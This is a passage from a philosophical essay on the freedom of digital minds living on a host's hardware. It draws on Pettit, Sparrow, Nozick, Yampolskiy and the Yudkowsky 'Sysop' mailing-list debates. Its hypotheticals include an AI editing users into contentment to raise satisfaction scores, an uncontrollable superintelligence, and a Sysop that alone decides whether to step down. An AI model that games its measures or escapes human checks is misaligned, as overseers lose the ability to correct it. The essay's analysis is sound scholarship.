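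Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. By utilitarian standards, this is almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might still get 90% or more of what they could want, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. This split seems good for dividing a galaxy, but it would be terrible for the million residents of the city. Their 0.01% would run only 100 of them at human speed, or all of them so slowly that one subjective day took 27 years.

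### A universe for each person

The compromise still requires somebody to weigh one kind of life against another. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) hopes to avoid that. He divides the problem of making an AI serve humanity into learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks combining them is the hardest step, because moral philosophers have failed to do it for centuries and results about voting suggest that no method can be fair to everyone. He proposes to skip that step by giving each person an "individual simulated universe" that a superintelligence continually adjusts to suit that person alone. People could visit each other or agree to share a universe, with a "divorce" option if sharing didn't work out.

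Giving each person their own simulated universe removes some conflicts. If one person wants a silent forest and another wants a nightclub in the same place, both can have what they want. Yampolskiy adds that if the AI makes a mistake in one universe, the damage stays there. Everyone also gets an undo button. He would let people be kings or slaves, or play the villain.

Yampolskiy's scheme can't satisfy anyone whose wishes concern other people, such as a father who wants his son to keep the family's religion, or the many people who want nobody anywhere to be cruel. Yampolskiy claims only that it is better for people who don't want others to have less suitable universes. He lists agents with extreme preferences as a danger because they might sabotage the machines, though he thinks the physical world would be easier to protect once most people had left it. He quotes Faggella, who imagined a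 singleton that guards the hardware while everyone else lives freely in virtual worlds. The scheme therefore needs a host at least as powerful as the Sysop, and Yampolskiy leaves the security of the machines to future work.

In a discussion of *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a similar plan for separate individual utopias, a commenter objects that residents may not be safe from each other's AIs. Suppose Bob, who has no wish to hurt anyone, ends up with an AI that wants to hurt Steve. Humans wrote the rules that protect Steve, and the AI is cleverer than they were, so it may find a loophole they couldn't have thought of. If so, separating the worlds isn't enough, and the AI running each world also has to be harmless to everyone outside it.

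Somebody must also divide the hardware, because private universes use a lot of it. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, but the first residents will live in data centres. How much computation each universe needs depends largely on who else is in it. Yampolskiy describes the other inhabitants as non-player characters, or philosophical zombies that behave like people but feel nothing. If they are simple programs, they may need little computation, but few people would want one as a close companion. If they are detailed enough to be convincing friends for a lifetime, the reasons for thinking that the user is conscious apply to them too. A city that can run a million minds could support fewer than 1,000 users if each had a universe with 1,000 conscious neighbours.

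Those neighbours would also have rights, at least on Yudkowsky's view that every conscious being is a citizen. They could refuse to stay in the user's world, or even to speak to him. The AI would then have to reconcile their wishes with his, which Yampolskiy wanted to avoid. The scheme therefore works only if the inhabitants are unconscious, and a host that wrongly believed they were might be running a world of people who existed only to please someone else.

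Two of Yampolskiy's other assumptions matter a good deal in a world with a host. The first is that the AI won't tamper with users to raise their satisfaction scores, although editing people into contentment might be easier than giving them what they want. The second is that users should probably forget they are in a simulation, because knowing it might make them feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. A user who has forgotten the host can't complain to it, ask for more hardware or withdraw consent, which is why Yudkowsky's *Buffy* fan had to remember the outside world.

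### ∀V and Stratified Utopia

Tamsin Leake's ∀V, a utopia under a friendly superintelligence called Elua, restricts who can come into existence as well as what residents can do to each other. A comment by Leake on the story *everything is okay*, also by Leake, sums up the rule on new people as "no kids allowed". New people can only be copies of people who already exist, because Leake considers the ethics of making children too hard to work out. When a commenter asks whether Elua would force people who want families to go without, Leake agrees that it would if no alternative satisfied them. One alternative is for two people to merge copies of their minds and let the merged mind choose to become childlike.

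A person can agree in advance to being copied, but a child can't agree to being created. For anyone worried about the capacity constraint, however, the rule forbids creating children when copying is the bigger problem. Children take years to raise, while copies can work immediately, and in Hanson's argument copies drive wages to subsistence. The rule about who may exist would still need a rule like Yudkowsky's about who pays.

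Leake would let residents modify their own minds and would roll them back to a backup if they seemed to be suffering too much. A commenter who distrusts powerful central systems would rather have three trusted friends decide, perhaps by majority vote, with an earlier version of himself revived to make the final choice. Leake replies that your past self is also a third party, and that you could trust Elua with anything you would trust your friends with. Leake also mentions a friend who had a terrible day on LSD and is now glad to have tried it. The friend would have disagreed during that day, so whoever holds the backups has to decide whether to follow what a resident wants while suffering or what they would think afterwards.

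*Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, divides resources by what people care about. Mundane values, such as raising children or going to parties, can be satisfied using only Earth and its neighbourhood. Exotic values, such as creating as much welfare as possible, can be satisfied in any galaxy and at a later time. Suppose that people with mundane values care 100 times as much about nearby resources as about distant ones, and that people with exotic values have the opposite preference. Each side scores 50.5 out of a possible 101 if they split everything in half, but 100 if each takes only the resources it cares about most.

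The essay arranges this future in ten levels that run outwards from a kinder version of today's Earth. Level 6 contains simulated worlds with recognisably human inhabitants, and the levels beyond it contain minds that aren't human. The most distant regions might contain nothing conscious, just matter in whatever arrangement our idealised values favour. The essay puts the chance of something like this at about 5%, the product of its guesses for efficient allocation (75%), a balance of the two kinds of values (50%), values that continue to favour different resources (45%) and an arrangement that lasts (30%).

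Like Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, this works because some people are easily satisfied. It fails where two sides want the same thing. The essay's author concedes, for example, that some people want a new temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, while others would mourn the loss of the mosque there. A commenter points out that some people's ideal worlds horrify others. Someone who thinks wild nature is full of suffering can't be content to leave it alone on Earth, however many galaxies she gets in exchange.

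Yampolskiy separates individuals and lets them visit each other, whereas *Stratified Utopia* separates whole ways of life and would use "firewalls" to stop people in the inner levels from finding out about the outer ones, partly because everyday concerns might feel trivial beside what was happening in distant galaxies. The essay admits that this is unfair to people who lead worse lives because they don't know that better ones exist. It would compensate them by moving them outwards when they die, if they would approve on reflection. Whoever runs the firewalls would have to keep the truth from people for their whole lives and then guess what they would have wanted if they had known it.

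### Can a simulated life be good?

A fair share of the hardware is worth little if a simulated life can't be a good one. Nozick gave the best-known reasons for doubt in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life. We want to do things, he said, not just feel as if we had done them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and somebody in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine would limit us to a reality no deeper than people can make.

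In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers defends life in virtual worlds. He argues that people in a virtual world make their own choices and deal with each other, whereas the experience machine gives you a life programmed in advance. He also argues that virtual objects are real digital objects and that friendships between people who meet there are real. In *The Virtual Society* (2025), Rodley builds on his work and argues that fully immersive virtual societies could add to their citizens' wellbeing even if they know the world is simulated.

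Chalmers's reply works well for the shared city. Ruth's neighbours are conscious, so she can help them or let them down, and her speech in the square took real courage. The reply is much less persuasive for a private universe full of zombies, where her closest friend feels nothing for her. Nozick's readers could also choose to stay out of the tank and go on living with their own bodies, but a digital mind like Ruth has no body to return to. She might control a robot in the physical world, but her mind would still run on somebody's computer.

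Dependence on a host adds a difficulty that neither side of the dispute has to face in the ordinary case. Chalmers's defence requires that Ruth's choices make a real difference, and in the city they do so only if the host lets them. Suppose she writes a novel and her neighbours love it only because the host has secretly edited them to. Her success is then as hollow as any success in Nozick's machine, although the neighbours are conscious and she did write the book. In the physical world, an accident such as a fire might destroy her manuscript but couldn't make critics praise it. Ruth would have the same evidence of success whether or not the host had edited her neighbours, so she can't find out by looking around her whether her novel is good.

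## Freedom under a host that does not interfere

If Ruth's host has never edited her neighbours' taste in novels or interfered with anyone else, and never will, then her success is real and she can do almost anything she likes. On 15 March 2001, people on a transhumanist mailing list argued about whether someone in her position would be free.

The host in their case was the Sysop. Worley complained that it would tell him what he couldn't do with his own computronium, made by his own nanobots. He blamed most of history's problems on people trying to control resources that didn't belong to them, so he preferred freedom with a risk of destruction to safety in a cage. He thought either would be better than the present, which he compared to a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

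Yudkowsky answered such complaints with a "Standing Challenge", which Jim Fehlinger quoted that evening. He asked critics to "name one concrete thing" they should be able to do that a Sysop would not let them do. Full control of their nanobots didn't count, because it was intangible, so critics had to say what they wanted to do with them. He claimed that the Sysop would not reduce anyone's freedom at all.

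Robert Bradbury tried to answer the challenge by suggesting a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours. Yudkowsky's rules might allow even something like this. In the same thread, he imagined a woman who had freely decided to let anyone copy, alter, use and destroy her if it made them a little happier. He saw nothing morally wrong with borrowing a copy of her, however horrifying people of our time would find it. Another participant, Emlyn, objected that nobody could answer the challenge because nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how far you expected the Sysop to decide correctly, but Worley's complaint was that the Sysop would be the one deciding.

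The two men had different ideas of freedom. Yudkowsky's was that you are free to the extent that nobody interferes with what you choose to do. Philosophers call this non-interference, or negative liberty, and its most famous defender is Isaiah Berlin. The Sysop does well by this measure. Atkins said that everyone under it could live as they wanted. In June 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that society and physics left him with far fewer choices than he would have inside a Friendly singleton. Every society tries to stop people from shooting each other, and he saw no moral difference between stopping them with an API error and threatening them with life in prison, except that the error works better and causes less fear.

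Eugen Leitl, who argued against Yudkowsky in that exchange, called absolute control of the hardware evil no matter who had it. He and Worley objected to the power itself, and Yudkowsky kept asking them to name a bad use of it.

### The kind master

Since the 1990s, the philosopher Philip Pettit has defended an older idea of freedom, under which Worley has a case. Pettit (2026) traces it to ancient Rome in *Domination and Subordination*. The Romans contrasted a slave, who depended on a master's will, with a free person, who could make a standard range of choices regardless of what anyone else wanted. Even if a kind master let a slave do as he liked all his life, the slave would still be unfree, because he would be acting by permission.

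In Pettit's terms, somebody interferes with your choice if they remove an option, replace it (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate you if they have the power to interfere at will. The power is "arbitrary" if nothing checks it, even if they use it well. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time, so the workers can speak only because their employer is willing to let them.

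Pettit thinks a free person needs enough of this protection, and as much as everyone else has, in the choices that matter for living well in a society, such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs, though not in every trivial choice. Under what he calls the eyeball test, people should be secure enough to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Residents fail this test about as badly as anyone could, because the host can remove, replace or misrepresent any option they have.

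Ruth doesn't have to know this to be unfree. Pettit says that a person under such power was unfree at the time even if they learned of it only afterwards. The dominating party must know about the power, because people can't use a power they don't know they have. By that reasoning, a company that has forgotten an old administrator password doesn't dominate anybody with it until an employee finds it.

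One party can also interfere with another without dominating them. Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines trying to drink less by giving you the key to his alcohol cabinet and making you promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. When you make him wait, you interfere with him on his own terms, so you don't dominate him. Ruth could similarly ask her host to refuse, for a month, any request to delete her memories of a failed marriage. But while Simpson could break the lock on his cabinet if you kept the key, Ruth has no way to hold her host to her instructions.

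### Pets of a friendly machine

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea to superintelligence. He begins with a remark from 1970 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, about what would happen once computers got control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow's argument goes like this:

1. We should want to be free.
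2. Nobody is free while something else dominates them.
3. Something dominates you if it can interfere arbitrarily in your choices, even if it never wants to.
4. Its power is arbitrary unless you can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, stop it.
5. People could not stop a superintelligence, however friendly it was.
6. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate us, and we should not want one to exist.

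Sparrow says that a benevolent dictator who interferes only for your own good is still a dictator. He says that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason", so it wouldn't be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted and then do it. A government has to give its citizens reasons that they accept, and if it can't, they must be able to check it, ultimately by overthrowing it. People who worry about superintelligence generally believe that it could defeat any such attempt, which is why they want it to be friendly, but the only thing stopping a friendly AI from "eating" us would be that it didn't want to.

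Sparrow also considers an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm us. He thinks we would still be unfree, since it could harm us if it did want to. For us to be free, the AI would have to be unable to want to harm us. He isn't sure that a machine with such limits would count as an agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Anyone who did would risk locking in the AI's mistakes about our interests.

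Sparrow's argument is about a machine far more intelligent than people, but with digital minds it also applies to much less intelligent hosts. A data-centre operator of average intelligence can stop a million residents, and they can't storm the building because they would have to plan the attack on the operator's processors. Suppose the operator has run their city for a century without interfering. If Sparrow is right, Ruth, who lives there, has been unfree the whole time, even though she has lived exactly as she chose.

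Sparrow expects people to try to please an AI as dogs try to please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will respond. These harms are real, but residents would avoid all of them if the host kept its existence secret. They would still be no freer by Pettit's definition. Anyone who thinks residents would lose nothing under a secret host probably agrees with Yudkowsky about freedom.

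Sparrow advises reconsidering whether to research AI at all. The corresponding advice for digital minds would be not to create any, because a mind made of software has to run on hardware. Once such minds exist, they can't choose to have no host, so they have to ask what could make a host's power acceptable.

### Should we want God not to exist?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in place of the AI. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anything you do, and nobody could overthrow God or face God as an equal. So if Sparrow is right, anyone who wants to be free should want God not to exist. Luck thinks many people will find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but wish they could.

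The comparison also weakens Sparrow's doubt about built-in limits. A perfectly good God can't want to do wrong, but philosophers of religion don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent. You are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but you are still an agent. Luck adds that Pettit wondered in 1997 whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of state he recommends.

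Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that this has to be bad. He compares two futures in which a superintelligence helps humanity become rich, decadent and frightened, until people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In the first, the AI can't act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, so we should want to be "optimally free", with as much freedom as we can have while something could still stop us for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and he cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

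The alien example shows that someone should be able to stop humanity, but not that their power should be unchecked. Pettit could accept a court restraining people who were about to enslave their neighbours, as long as there was some check on the court. Parents are also subject to checks, since a court can take their child away, and unlike a host's power over a resident, theirs ends when the child grows up.

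Still, Luck has shown that someone can accept everything Sparrow says about freedom and choose the host anyway. If the alternative were Yudkowsky's hell polis, most of us would give up a good deal of freedom to prevent it. Sparrow allows that we might sometimes have to agree to become an AI's pets, but insists that we should see this as a threat and not a promise. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort of ruler. Somebody has to build the host, so it would not be good by definition, as God is in Swinburne's sense.

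### Motives as reliable as physical law

Yudkowsky would say that a Sysop isn't a master, because he thought a nonhuman mind's motives could be as reliable as physical law. He asked what difference it made, except to human psychology, whether a mind or a law of physics was protecting you.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followers of Pettit hold that only agents can dominate, where agents are roughly things that can act intentionally on their beliefs and desires. A cliff limits where you can walk, but you don't need its permission to walk elsewhere. When a mind could stop you but doesn't, you are walking with its permission.

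But the residents of Yudkowsky's Sysop may be free under Pettit's theory. According to Simpson, Pettit usually requires an external check, because someone who thinks it wrong to interfere with you might still do it out of weakness or malice. In one place, though, he accepts an internal check if it disables the person, as a phobia does. For example, a man who owns a knife but faints at the sight of blood doesn't dominate you. The Sysop might meet Pettit's standard if it were equally unable to interfere.

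A Sysop would be like a law of nature only if it were unable to interfere, not just reliably unwilling. One that could interfere but always decides to leave people alone still has a master's power over them, even if it is kind. Yudkowsky's Sysop seems to be like this, since he expected it to give up the role if the arrangement stopped serving Friendliness, which means it must be able to reconsider. That ability makes it a better guardian than a rigid machine, but less like a law of nature.

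Worley's mindless version might still be able to dominate Ruth. Pettit counts a system as an agent, conscious or not, if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. By that test, a layer that only compares each request with a fixed list is close to being a lock, but a layer that can work out whether Ruth really consents to something may be an agent, and so able to dominate her.

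### Is anyone free of domination?

Simpson thinks nobody could ever meet Pettit's standard for freedom. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with him alone, though any two could do it together. If one is hostile and the others are kind, the slave is clearly unfree, because two masters could interfere with him as soon as either of the kind ones changed her mind. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds before anyone hurt him, but Simpson concludes that he is still unfree because he would still be wise to keep them happy.

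His real-world example is a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who takes water from a village well against caste rules. If every villager came to reject caste, he could draw water without worry. But only their convictions would stop them from attacking him, and for Pettit a master's convictions do not make a slave free. Everyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals, is in the same position.

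Pettit says that citizens keep the state from dominating them by being ready to resist it together, if necessary by revolution. Simpson adds that this creates a dilemma. A people strong enough to overthrow a government is also strong enough to crush any one person, but if the people are too weak to overthrow it, the state dominates everyone.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a similar objection in a 2023 book. In a passage that Pettit quotes, he asks whether you would suffer if every other will turned against you. Since you plainly would, he argues that Pettit's kind of domination is inescapable. Pettit replies that strangers could always combine against you, but no agent with power over you exists until they do. In a café full of hostile racists, a visitor is in danger either way, but the customers dominate him only once each knows that the others would back him up.

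Some republicans think that a whole social system can dominate people even if they have no identifiable superior. An example might be a resident whom every landlord in a free market turns away. Elena Icardi argues that Kolodny's criticisms don't apply to Dorothea Gädeke's version of this view. In *Replies*, Kolodny suggests that if Icardi is right, it is because Gädeke's account isn't about domination.

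None of this helps a host much. It already exists, knows what it can do, and needs nobody's cooperation, so it dominates Ruth on Pettit's view as well as Simpson's. Simpson's villagers would have to agree on an attack and overcome anyone who defended the victim, but the host only has to type a command. Even if complete freedom from domination is impossible, people can have much more of it than Ruth does.

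But Simpson's dilemma also partly supports Yudkowsky's position. No mob could hurt Ruth under a Sysop, because the Sysop would refuse the mob's requests, so her neighbours wouldn't dominate her even by Simpson's strict test. But nobody could resist the Sysop. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that if more than one party had full control of the lowest layer, people could easily end up with fewer choices, because they might need harsh social rules to live together. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue. If so, Yudkowsky can argue that it is better to rely on a mind designed to be good than on one's neighbours. However, a villager whose neighbours turn against him may still find one who will hide him, while Ruth would have nobody to protect her if her only host turned against her.

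Kolodny's own explanation of what is wrong with slavery, as Pettit describes it, is that we object to subordination, which means ranking below another individual person. A company or a state can't outrank anybody, because people and organisations don't belong on the same scale. Subordination also requires that the stronger party use or endorse its power, or that the weaker one submit. A superintelligence that never interfered might therefore subordinate nobody, while a company's night-shift administrator who enjoyed having power over the residents would subordinate them. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable too, although he thinks inferiority is the more obvious wrong. He adds that inequality matters less when it is brief, limited to certain matters or easy to escape. But a host's power is usually permanent and covers everything.

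### Making the host answerable

Pettit's remedy is to make power answerable to those under it. Atkins thought the Sysop already had similar accountability, since he compared it to the United States Constitution. But the Sysop would be constitution, court and police at once, whereas the people who enforce the Constitution are separate from each other and from the government they restrain.

Simpson's account of Pettit suggests that any check on a host should still work after the host has turned against it. For example, if you have an equal vote only because the government lets you have it, you don't control the government.

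Elections fail this test if the voters run on the host's machines. Suppose 600,000 residents want to replace the host and 400,000 want to keep it. The host can count every vote honestly and still win by making 200,001 copies of its supporters. It can also run its opponents at a tenth of normal speed, so that a 30-day campaign gives them three days to organise. Outsiders could prevent both tricks by keeping the electoral register and the clock, and allowing one vote for each original person. They would find it harder to detect that the host had restored some of its opponents, as it once restored Ruth.

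If the host loses anyway, somebody has to make it hand over the machines. Fehlinger raised this problem when he answered the Standing Challenge. His suggestions included leaving the Sysop and dismissing it by a unanimous decision of the residents. Yudkowsky replied that the Sysop would stop being a Sysop under pressures sufficient to break the scenario, and that anyone who wished could then leave. The Sysop would therefore decide when its term was over. A Friendly one might well resign if everybody asked it to, but the residents could not force it to. By Pettit's standards, Fehlinger had met the challenge, because dismissing your ruler is a concrete thing that you should be able to do.

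Courts have similar problems. A host could rehearse its arguments on copies of the judge, just as it could rehearse a contract on copies of Ruth. If a witness damaged its case, it could restore everyone in the courtroom to their state from the previous day and explain the missing time as a recess. A judge outside the machines would be much safer, as Bragg's was when he sued Linden Lab, but the host could still choose what she saw if all her evidence came through its network. She would need inspectors who could examine the machines without the host's permission, and police who could take over the building without harming the people inside the computers.

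Dividing the keys is more promising. Simpson describes a nuclear launch that requires a president, a defence minister and the head of the general staff to turn their keys at the same time. A host could similarly make it impossible to copy, restore or edit a resident unless several keyholders agreed. But the city might also need their agreement for urgent repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five keyholders, each with an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse and a separate 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. The table shows the result.

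| Keys needed, out of five | Chance that enough keyholders agree to an abuse | Chance that too few are available for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five keys keeps both risks below 1%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. But if all five keyholders work for one company, their boss can give them all the same order. Pettit would also ask whether the keyholders act as a group. If they have no common plan, no agent yet has power over Ruth, but if they meet regularly to decide what to do about the residents, they act as a single agent that dominates her. Simpson would say they dominate her even if they never meet.

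The keyholders also have to live on machines the host doesn't own, such as machines owned by a residents' cooperative. Even then, keys can't prevent the crudest abuse, because anybody who gets into the building can cut the power.

A city could also require its operators to live on the same machines as everyone else, which would give them a reason to maintain shared equipment such as the cooling system. But most of a host's powers work on one resident at a time, so an operator could restore Ruth to her state from last Tuesday without taking any risk. The operators would be Ruth's equals only if they were as exposed to these powers as she was. If any of ten operators could pause the other nine, though, the first to act would win, and a nervous one might act early. It would be safer to return to divided keys and require several approvals for any command against anyone, including operators.

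Finally, each resident could have an AI advocate. It could read rules she had no time to read, warn her when somebody was manipulating her, and argue her case as fast as the host could answer. This would be valuable if the host was careless or overworked, but much less useful if the host was hostile, because a host can edit an advocate on its own machines as easily as it can edit the resident. If the host built the advocate, the resident would have to trust the host before she could trust the advocate.

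An advocate running on somebody else's machines could do more. Suppose it talks to Ruth every evening and remembers what she says. If the host restores her to an earlier state, the advocate will notice that she has forgotten their last conversation, and it can alert a court. The host couldn't have an unrestored copy of her take the calls, because the copy would complain. To hide the restoration, the host would have to forge her side of every conversation or edit her well enough to fool someone who knew her, and a single mistake might expose it.

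Outsiders of this kind can watch a company or a state, but a Sysop has none because every machine in human space runs on top of it. Fehlinger pointed out that a Sysop would also have to be able to out-think any group of its clients, in case they conspired against it. That would include a group of a million residents and their million advocates. If they could force the Sysop to answer to them, they could also overpower it, and it could no longer guarantee to protect each of them from the rest.

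## The right to leave

A resident who can't make her host answer to her might still be able to leave it. Suppose Ruth has had enough of the city. She could move to a mountain village that runs on the same machines, move to another host that would run her in a different data centre, or buy her own hardware and run herself on it.

Moving to the village would free her from her neighbours, the city's laws and the noise, but not from the host, which could pause, copy or restore her there as easily as before and would still have her old backups. A host could offer ten thousand worlds, with free movement between them, without giving up any of its power. Yampolskiy's private universes are varied, but they too offer only moves between worlds on the same host.

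If she moved to another host, the old operator would no longer control her, as long as it kept no copy, but the new operator would have the same nine powers over her. She could move again if the new operator treated her badly, provided there were competing hosts. If she owned her hardware, she would be her own host, though she would still depend on whoever sold her electricity.

Owning the hardware isn't enough to guarantee the right to leave if someone else controls a layer beneath it. Worley could have used his own computronium only through the Sysop's interface, so buying a machine would not have freed him from the Sysop's control.

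### Nozick's worlds

Robert Nozick, who invented the experience machine, also worked out what life might be like if everybody could always leave. The last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes a model that works like this:

1. You imagine a world to live in, with whatever inhabitants you like, and it comes into existence.
2. Every rational inhabitant has the same power. They can stay in your world or leave for one they imagine themselves, whose inhabitants can do the same.
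3. If some of them leave, you can stay in what remains of your world or imagine another.
4. This continues until, perhaps, some worlds keep all their inhabitants. These are the stable worlds.

Nozick calls a world stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would prefer and that they think would last. He calls a world an "association" if all its inhabitants are free to leave for any other association they can imagine. Writing while the Berlin Wall still stood, he calls a world an "east-berlin" if it keeps any of them in.

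No group inside a stable world would be better off seceding together. An absolute monarch couldn't exploit everyone in such a world, because the subjects would all leave for an identical world without the monarch.

Nozick then works out what each member would receive. The members of a world won't admit you if you would take more from them than they gain from you, so the most you can receive is what they gain. You don't have to accept less, because other worlds that value you equally can outbid any lower offer. They can't collude to keep your share down, since you can always imagine another world that would bid for you. So everyone receives their *marginal contribution*, the difference that their presence makes to the others. Suppose having Ruth as a storyteller is worth 80 to each of several worlds. If one offers her only 50, another will offer 60, and the bidding will continue until it reaches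 80.

This is less mercenary than it sounds, because what the others give up may be worth far more to Ruth than to them. They lose almost nothing by keeping her company, which may be most of what she wants. Nozick therefore expects people to choose worlds full of others as talented as themselves, where nobody is the "queen bee". The members of a world could also share everything equally, but only if they all believed in doing so, since anyone who disagreed would leave.

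In Nozick's thought experiment, you have an unfair advantage because you imagine the inhabitants of your world as well as the world itself. You could imagine people who want nothing more than to be slaves there, and no other world could attract them away. He therefore rules out any description of the inhabitants from which it follows logically, or causally as far as you know, that they want to stay. Hosts of digital minds would have to be bound by a real law to the same effect, and it would be hard to enforce, because a host can create residents who love the place or edit the ones who don't. If nobody ever leaves a city of digital minds, that alone doesn't show whether the city is wonderful or the host has altered the residents.

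He doesn't prove that any stable world exists. For example, if a community of n people produced n² units of welfare and shared them equally, each member would get n, so people would keep leaving for bigger communities.

The philosopher Ralf Bader argues in *The framework for utopia* that people's staying in a community is good evidence that it suits them only if they stay because they think it is the best one available, and not because moving costs too much or somebody is coercing them. He adds that people in Nozick's scheme can choose their association but not the "meta-association" that contains all the associations, which for Nozick is a minimal state. When the communities run on a host's machines, the host is the meta-association, so Ruth can choose freely between the city and the village and still have no say in who runs them both.

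### Archipelago

Nozick lists several ways the actual world differs from his model. You can't create your ideal neighbours by imagining them. It costs money to find out about other communities and to travel to them. Some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, and some will attack their neighbours. He would have a central authority enforce the right to leave, but he doesn't discuss how to control that authority, because he has "nothing special to add" to the standard literature.

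He also leaves open what people who leave may take with them and what they owe. A community might have paid for someone's education after they promised to use their skills there. A digital mind could owe much more. Hanson's copied lawyers may start life in debt for the hardware they run on, and a host that could refuse to release anyone who owed it money would have a strong incentive to keep them in debt.

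Nozick admits that "If you don't like it here, leave" has less force than "If you don't like it here, don't join", because people form ties to a community once they live in it. He suggests that before joining, they ask for a contract in which the community promises compensation if it changes for the worse, which they could spend on moving. But a mind that began its life on the host's machines never joined, so it had no chance to ask for such a contract.

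People can also sign the right away by contract. Nozick thinks a free system would let you sell yourself into slavery, though nobody may make that choice for you. Suppose Ruth signs away her right to leave and the host then copies her. The copy remembers signing. If the copy is a different person, Ruth has made the choice for somebody else, and by Nozick's rule the copy is free to go. If the copy is the same person as Ruth, her one signature could bind every copy the host makes, even a million of them.

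The blogger Scott Alexander describes the enforcer that Nozick left vague. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard reveals a group of unknown islands and gives a free ship to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends to start a colony. The colonies set their own rules, including bans on sexual deviancy, slurs and open boxes of donuts. A central government called UniGov stops them from invading or polluting each other. Its most important job is to make sure that people can leave their colony, especially if they were born there.

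Suppose a couple in a conservative Christian colony have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can ask for a ticket at the nearest UniGov embassy, and UniGov will fly her to a lesbian colony the next day, free of charge. She knows the colony exists because every child in the archipelago has to take a class on the other communities, taught by a UniGov representative. If no colony appeals to her, she can move to the capital, which admits anyone. If her neighbours try to stop her or threaten her family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field".

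Alexander's scheme deals with the cost of moving, ignorance and enforcement, and it guarantees a destination, but it needs some changes before it would work for digital minds. If a host refused to let Ruth go and UniGov burned its data centre, Ruth would die along with everyone else UniGov was trying to protect. UniGov would have to take the operator's money or freedom instead and leave the machines intact. If UniGov also ran the machines for every colony, people could move between worlds on its hardware but could not leave UniGov itself. Alexander doesn't worry much about this, because he imagines UniGov's citizens as intensely proud of it.

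Critics disagree about how many people would use the right to leave. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, a LessWrong essay, objects that if this right overrides everything else, communities will keep splitting until each has only one or two people. By contrast, *Exit Voice and Empire* (2014) argues that when one group is much larger and more successful than the rest, a dissatisfied member usually gains more by using "voice", or trying to change the group slightly, than by starting a new one. Ruth seems more likely to stay too long than to leave too soon, because her friends and customers are all in the city. A host that understood this could treat her quite badly before she left.

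### Leaving the Sysop

On 15 March 2001 Fehlinger asked whether anyone could leave the Sysop for good, because he was worried about how it might change over an endless future. He asked whether one resident could split off a universe of her own, take direct control of her computronium, and leave the Sysop and everybody else behind. He also asked whether two friends could leave together, and whether all the residents could agree to abandon the Sysop.

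Yudkowsky answered two hours later. He thought that only a catastrophe like the one in Egan's *Permutation City*, where a whole simulated universe collapses, could break the Sysop Scenario, and he called this "totally implausible". If it did happen, he wrote, "you can leave in your Eganic lifeboat". Torture and child abuse might then return, but he considered that better than extinction, which by assumption was the alternative. He quoted Fehlinger's three questions at the end of his message without answering them one by one, and he didn't say whether anyone could leave while the Sysop Scenario was still working.

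His worry about cruel independent hosts suggests that they couldn't. Once Ruth was beyond the Sysop's reach, she could create minds and torture them, and nobody could stop her. Nozick's model doesn't have this problem, because a torturer's victims would imagine somewhere better and go there. The people Ruth created on her own hardware would be stuck, because only the Sysop could enforce their right to leave, and it would have no power there. A Sysop that wanted everyone to be able to leave would therefore have a reason to stop Ruth from leaving.

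The Sysop could try to make it safe for Ruth to leave alone by giving her only enough hardware to run herself. But she could build more, or pause herself and run a victim in her place. If she left with a friend, whichever of them controlled the machines would become the other's host, and the other would have nobody to appeal to if the friendship went wrong. If everyone left together, the only people left for the Sysop to protect would be those who didn't exist yet, and it might refuse for their sake.

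In *Re: Stem Cell Debate*, a thread from August 2001, someone asked what would stop a group from using its freedom to dismantle the Sysop Scenario and set up a society with no freedom. A defender of the scenario replied that the Sysop would prevent it. That answer is reasonable for people who want to rule others, but Fehlinger was asking about people who only wanted to govern themselves. The Sysop would still have to tell the two groups apart before they left, because it couldn't check on them afterwards.

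### What a resident needs in order to leave

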